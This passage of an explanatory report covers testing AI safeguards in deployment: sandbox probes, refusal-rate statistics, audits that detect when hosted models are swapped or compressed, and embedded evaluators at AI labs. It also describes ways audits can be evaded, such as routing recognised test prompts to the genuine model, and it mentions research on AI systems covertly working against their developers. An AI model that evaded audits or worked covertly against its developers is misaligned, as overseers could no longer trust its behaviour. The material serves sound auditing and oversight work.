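Users can easily run the probe wrongly. Claude Code lets them type commands themselves, but those usually run outside the sandbox, so typing the probe doesn't test the sandbox. Before version 2.1.260, strict mode sandboxed typed commands too, so a test procedure written for those versions could now raise a false alarm. If Claude asks to retry the blocked command outside the sandbox and the user approves, the file will appear even though the sandbox works.

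A failed write is weak evidence by itself that a sandbox blocks writes, because a full disk would also cause one. A tester can therefore also try an action that should succeed. The table shows a small set of probes for a sandbox with default settings.

| Action by a sandboxed command | Expected result | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file in the project folder | Succeeds | Something other than the sandbox is blocking writes |
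| Create a file in the home folder | Fails | The sandbox is off, or its rules are wider than intended |
| Connect to a site that nobody has approved | Fails, or waits for approval | The network limits are not working |

The expected result of a test can depend on the operating system. Anthropic suggests checking that Claude Code is masking a credential file by asking Claude to display the file from a sandboxed command. The output should contain a placeholder on Linux and WSL2, but on macOS the command should fail to read the file. A test script that expects a placeholder on every system would therefore wrongly report a fault on macOS.

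A company can run such probes automatically and have its management console record the results instead of the setting. In the example of the 1,000 laptops, the console would have shown 810 working sandboxes rather than a policy applied to 100% of machines. A script outside the sandbox should check whether the file exists, so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's account.

Similar tests work for other protections. A developer can configure a filter to block a meaningless phrase, ask the model to repeat it, and record whether any of it reaches the user. The developer can check whether a guardrail runs in time by slowing it down by several seconds on a test system and seeing whether the tool waits. An administrator can check whether an agent fails open by removing a required package from a spare machine and starting the agent.

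### Tests to repeat after a change

If a laptop passed a probe in March and received a new operating system in April, the March result is only weak evidence that it would still pass. The changes below are the most likely to invalidate an earlier result.

| Change | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or its kernel | The sandbox probes | An update can change what the sandbox is allowed to do |
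| Model format | Refusal tests on the old and new formats | Quality scores can hold steady while refusals fall |
| Chip, or the software that runs calculations on it | Refusal tests at the batch sizes that customers get | The order of calculation can change an answer |
| Provider | Refusal tests, filter timing and a check that logs arrive | The new provider may use other settings, and its monitoring may differ |

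The integrator can schedule tests for its own changes, but a provider may change a hosted model's serving stack without notice. A small set of refusal tests run daily can reveal a change with a large effect. Detecting a change that rarely affects responses takes far more prompts, and having many possible configurations to test adds to the work.

### From 216 configurations to 12

Suppose a firm sells a coding agent for macOS, Linux, native Windows and WSL2. It runs the model on its own servers, in three formats, at three batch sizes and on three types of chip. Customers can choose whether the output filter checks text before or after they see it. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 configurations.

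In pairwise testing, every value of one setting appears at least once with every value of each other setting. There are 12 pairs of operating system and model format, and each test can include only one of them, so the firm needs at least 12 tests. The following 12 tests cover all 89 pairs of values.

| Test | User's system | Model format | Batch size | Filter checks text | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
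| 1 | macOS | 16-bit | 1 | Before display | A |
| 2 | macOS | 8-bit | 8 | After display | B |
| 3 | macOS | 4-bit | 32 | Before display | C |
| 4 | Linux | 16-bit | 8 | After display | C |
| 5 | Linux | 8-bit | 32 | Before display | A |
| 6 | Linux | 4-bit | 1 | After display | B |
| 7 | Windows | 16-bit | 32 | Before display | B |
| 8 | Windows | 8-bit | 1 | After display | C |
| 9 | Windows | 4-bit | 8 | Before display | A |
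| 10 | WSL2 | 16-bit | 1 | After display | A |
| 11 | WSL2 | 8-bit | 8 | Before display | B |
| 12 | WSL2 | 4-bit | 32 | After display | C |

These tests would find a fault that occurs whenever a 4-bit model runs on chip A, because test 9 includes that pair. They would miss a fault that also requires a batch size of 32. Tests 3, 5 and 9 each include two of the three conditions, but no test includes all three.

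NIST's research on combinatorial testing supports the method but also shows its limits. NIST's researchers found that one or two settings triggered most failures in several kinds of software, but some failures needed three or more, up to a maximum of six. Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault needed at least three, because it occurred only on a TPU with certain batch sizes and certain model configurations. Covering every combination of three settings would take the invented firm at least 36 tests.

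Knowing how the system is designed can reduce the number of tests. A user's operating system shouldn't affect the arithmetic on a server, so the firm could test the sandbox on the four operating systems and test refusals separately on the server's 54 combinations. This assumes that refusals don't depend on the operating system, but they might if the agent includes the operating system's name in the model's prompt.

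Pairwise coverage also gives no extra weight to popular configurations. If 70% of customers use a combination that isn't among the 12, the firm should add it. Some tests also need many prompts in each configuration. One run can show whether a sandbox blocks a write, but a change in refusals may affect only one prompt in hundreds.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful prompts to a new configuration, and the model refuses them all. If each prompt has an independent probability p of getting a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

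(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

A test with no failures in about 300 trials rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate could still be just under 1%, and at that rate a service that received 100,000 similar prompts a month would give nearly 1,000 harmful answers.

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

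n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.16% | 1,871 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The middle rate is Kadadekar's corrected figure for answers that changed with the batch size. Running 1,871 trials on each of the 12 configurations above would require 22,452 answers. One failure would show that the problem exists, but not whether it has become more common. A tester would need nearly 15,000 prompts in each of two separate samples to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.16% from one of 0.32%.

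These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request don't count as 300 independent trials, since the model may respond to them all in the same way. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. An attacker searches for the prompts that work, so a low failure rate on a random sample gives little assurance against attack.

Trials can't detect a fault if they don't reproduce the conditions that trigger it. For example, a million prompts sent one at a time would never reveal a fault that occurs only when prompts are processed in batches of 16.

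Scoring errors matter more as failures become rarer. In 1,871 answers with a true failure rate of 0.16%, a tester should expect about three failures. If an automatic scorer wrongly flags 0.5% of answers, it will also produce about nine false alarms. A person therefore has to read the flagged answers, which is practical when there are about a dozen.

### Comparing two configurations on the same prompts

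A tester who wants to know whether a new configuration is worse can get more from the same number of prompts by running each one under both configurations. Differences between easy and hard prompts then cancel out. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 harmful prompts to the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model, with these invented results:

| | 4-bit version refuses | 4-bit version complies |
|---|---|---|
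| **16-bit version refuses** | 920 | 20 |
| **16-bit version complies** | 5 | 55 |

McNemar's test uses only the 25 prompts on which the versions disagree. If compression had no overall effect on refusals, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b for the changes from refusing to complying and c for the reverse, the test calculates:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (20 − 5)² ÷ 25 = 9

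A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation shows that a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing makes the data much more informative. If the firm had compared only the totals, 60 harmful answers against 75, a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

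Firms should still report b and c, the counts of changes in each direction, separately. If 100 refusals became compliant answers and 100 compliant answers became refusals, McNemar's test statistic would be zero, although the model now treated 200 prompts differently. The new refusals would not stop an attacker who wanted an answer to one of the 100 requests the model previously refused.

Capability controls, like those in Kadadekar's batching studies, are ordinary questions that the tester runs under the same two configurations. If 2.5% of those answers changed too, the new configuration would probably be unstable in general, and the engineers should look at the arithmetic. If almost none changed, the problem would be specific to refusals, and they should look at possible causes such as the chat template or default instructions. The controls help explain the change but don't make it less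 serious, because the firm's 4-bit version gives 15 more harmful answers per 1,000 prompts in either case.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous make another useful control. Without them, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

A tester also needs to know how much answers vary when nothing has changed. The simplest way to measure this is to run the old configuration twice and count the disagreements. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which describes a method for auditing hosted models, included this kind of check in its test for compression. The method did not flag two separate runs of the 16-bit model, which makes its positive results more believable. The check matters most when a product picks tokens at random, since refusals can then differ between two identical runs.

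Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which configuration produced them. In one of Kadadekar's studies, the AI judge saw only the prompt and the answer, so knowledge of the other requests in the batch could not influence its verdict.

### Checking a hosted model from outside

An integrator that rents a model usually can't choose the chip or see the precision, so it has to infer changes from the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method for this. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the hosted service and from a trusted copy of the model, with random sampling on. The test then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and computes:

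distance = average match within the trusted sample + average match within the service's sample − 2 × average match between the samples

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance between them should be close to zero. The auditor works out how large that distance gets by chance, and treats the service as different if the measured distance falls in the top 5% of those chance distances.

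In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked version 77.4% of the time. (Watermarking slightly changes a model's word choices so that others can recognise its text.) The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from full precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. Some differed more than if the provider had substituted another model.

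The 11 results don't cover refusals, because the models in the simulations were continuing paragraphs from Wikipedia. But the method works with any prompts, and an auditor can compare whether answers pass an automatic check instead of comparing their text. An auditor could therefore test safety directly by using harmful prompts and checking for refusals. This would probably require more samples, because reducing each answer to "refused" or "complied" discards most of the information.

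A positive result doesn't show why a service differs. *AgentProv* (2026) examined nine hosted models on OpenRouter, a site that passes requests to many providers. For five of them, the provider counted more tokens in each prompt than the auditor had sent, which suggests that the provider was adding hidden instructions. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, so an auditor who assumed that every flag meant a swapped model could wrongly accuse a provider. The flag would still be useful for safety, because hidden instructions can affect refusals too.

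Partial substitution is harder to detect. A provider might send one request in ten to a cheaper model, and no single answer would reveal it. According to *Broken on Arrival* (2026), an earlier study found that output-based checks are unreliable against both partial substitution and compression. *KBF* (2026), which compares an official service with a reseller's, found that its chance of detecting partial substitution depends on the share of requests diverted and on the substitute model.

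*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results. Its method scores each answer against the claimed model, counts the unusually high scores, and compares that count with counts from legitimate configurations of the model. An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges, and a few minutes on a GPU. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

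*API-TAIL* accepts a range of legitimate ways to serve a model, to avoid accusing honest providers. This is sensible for catching fraud, but an integrator may also care about differences within that range. If an accepted change to the serving software turned some refusals into answers, a service could pass the audit and still refuse less often than the configuration the lab tested.

An outside auditor can sometimes detect that a model has been compressed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that whether an auditor can distinguish a 4-bit version from a 16-bit one depends on the prompts and the model. Failing to detect compression with one set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the provider uses the original format.

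*Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists five ways a provider can deviate, from honest differences in software to deliberate evasion. It warns that the model name in a response may be false, and that other researchers have trained a model to imitate the behaviour auditors test for. A dishonest provider that recognised test prompts could also send them to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. Auditors can reduce this risk by making their prompts look like ordinary traffic and changing them often.

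A developer that releases open weights can check the companies that host them. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has a tool for this called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot has an advantage over most outside auditors because it knows how it intended its models to run.

### An audit that measured safety

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured harmful behaviour as well as model identity. They studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three in depth.

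Of 24 models sold by the three services, 11 failed an identity test and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On one medical exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, but the versions sold under that name scored about 37%. Harmfulness scores ranged from about 0.23 points below the official score to nearly double it, depending on the service and model.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a different harmfulness score proves that the service doesn't reproduce the official model's behaviour, but doesn't identify the cause. A service that passes could still behave differently next week, since the provider can change the model behind it. These resellers are also an extreme case. Most were run by anonymous individuals, so their failure rate can't be applied to a large cloud company with a contract to supply the model.

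The study is still a useful model for integrators because it measures the behaviour that matters. A firm that uses a closed model can't obtain a trusted copy of the weights, but it can compare a cloud partner's version with the lab's own service. It can also save the results of its refusal tests and compare later results with them, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting drift. Neither comparison would catch a weakness that both versions share.

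### What an auditor may see and publish

Outside tests can show that something changed, but finding the cause usually takes access to the lab's systems. Until recently, outside reviewers often worked mainly from documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

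Attestation could help show an outsider that a production server runs the tested configuration, but it doesn't replace the testing.

The newest form of access is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors.

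OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December.

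| Form of access | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August report | The report alone | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Attestation | A fingerprint of the software on one machine | No general rule; it depends on the customer's contract |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
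| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

A lab can redact much of an audit's evidence even when it has no veto over the conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they have to take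 on trust.

The terms there also look broader than those EconoTimes reports. METR describes a right to redact any non-public information, while EconoTimes describes redactions within predefined categories. But Anthropic decides what falls within a category, so the practical difference may be small.

Apollo and Transluce negotiated similar rights to explain the limits on their work. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Its complete findings, including those the public can't see, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management.

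Critics consider OpenAI's programme too narrow. Chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it has is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

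*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. Mowshowitz compares the work of Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, to contract work for OpenAI, because the main audience for it is OpenAI's own researchers.

Leaving internal chat out of an audit could matter for conditional guarantees. An evaluator who saw only documentation could have missed the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI's responders did.

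### Do these audits cover what customers use?

Outside assessments mostly don't test these conditions. According to OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". METR will first examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's first published assessment under its new arrangement with Anthropic concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed agents that the companies use internally.

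Internal use is also a deployment, with its own sandboxes and monitors. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise there, long before release, and that they depend partly on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. An evaluator who checked that coverage at OpenAI early in 2026 might have noticed that the reasoning monitors didn't cover the cybersecurity tests. An evaluation team with only a few people and a few months could reasonably start with internal use.

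But none of the announced assignments includes checking whether a cloud partner's copy of a model refuses as often as the lab's own, or whether a sandbox works on customers' laptops. Transluce comes closest in one respect, because it will publish results only for released models, but it is assessing how good OpenAI's internal tests are rather than the configurations customers receive.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, warned that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She also noted that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

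An auditor also needs a specific claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute. She is writing about loss-of-control risks, for which the science is young. Claims about deployment environments are often easier to state. For example, an evaluator with access to the servers and test records could check the claim "We tested refusals at the precision that customers receive."

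In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo designed the approach for scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers, but it would suit conditional guarantees equally well. A lab could publish the conditions for each guarantee, and the evaluator could check a sample of them against the live service. The checks could cover the precision used on each type of chip, whether requests reach the intended servers, and whether the filters run in the documented mode.

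EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, covering how to fund them, secure their access and keep them independent. If such a scheme required evaluators to check live services, customers would learn things about the serving stack that they can't find out by sending prompts. Evaluators at Anthropic still couldn't inspect customers' own machines, so a company would have to run the sandbox probe itself to find out whether its Linux laptops have bubblewrap.
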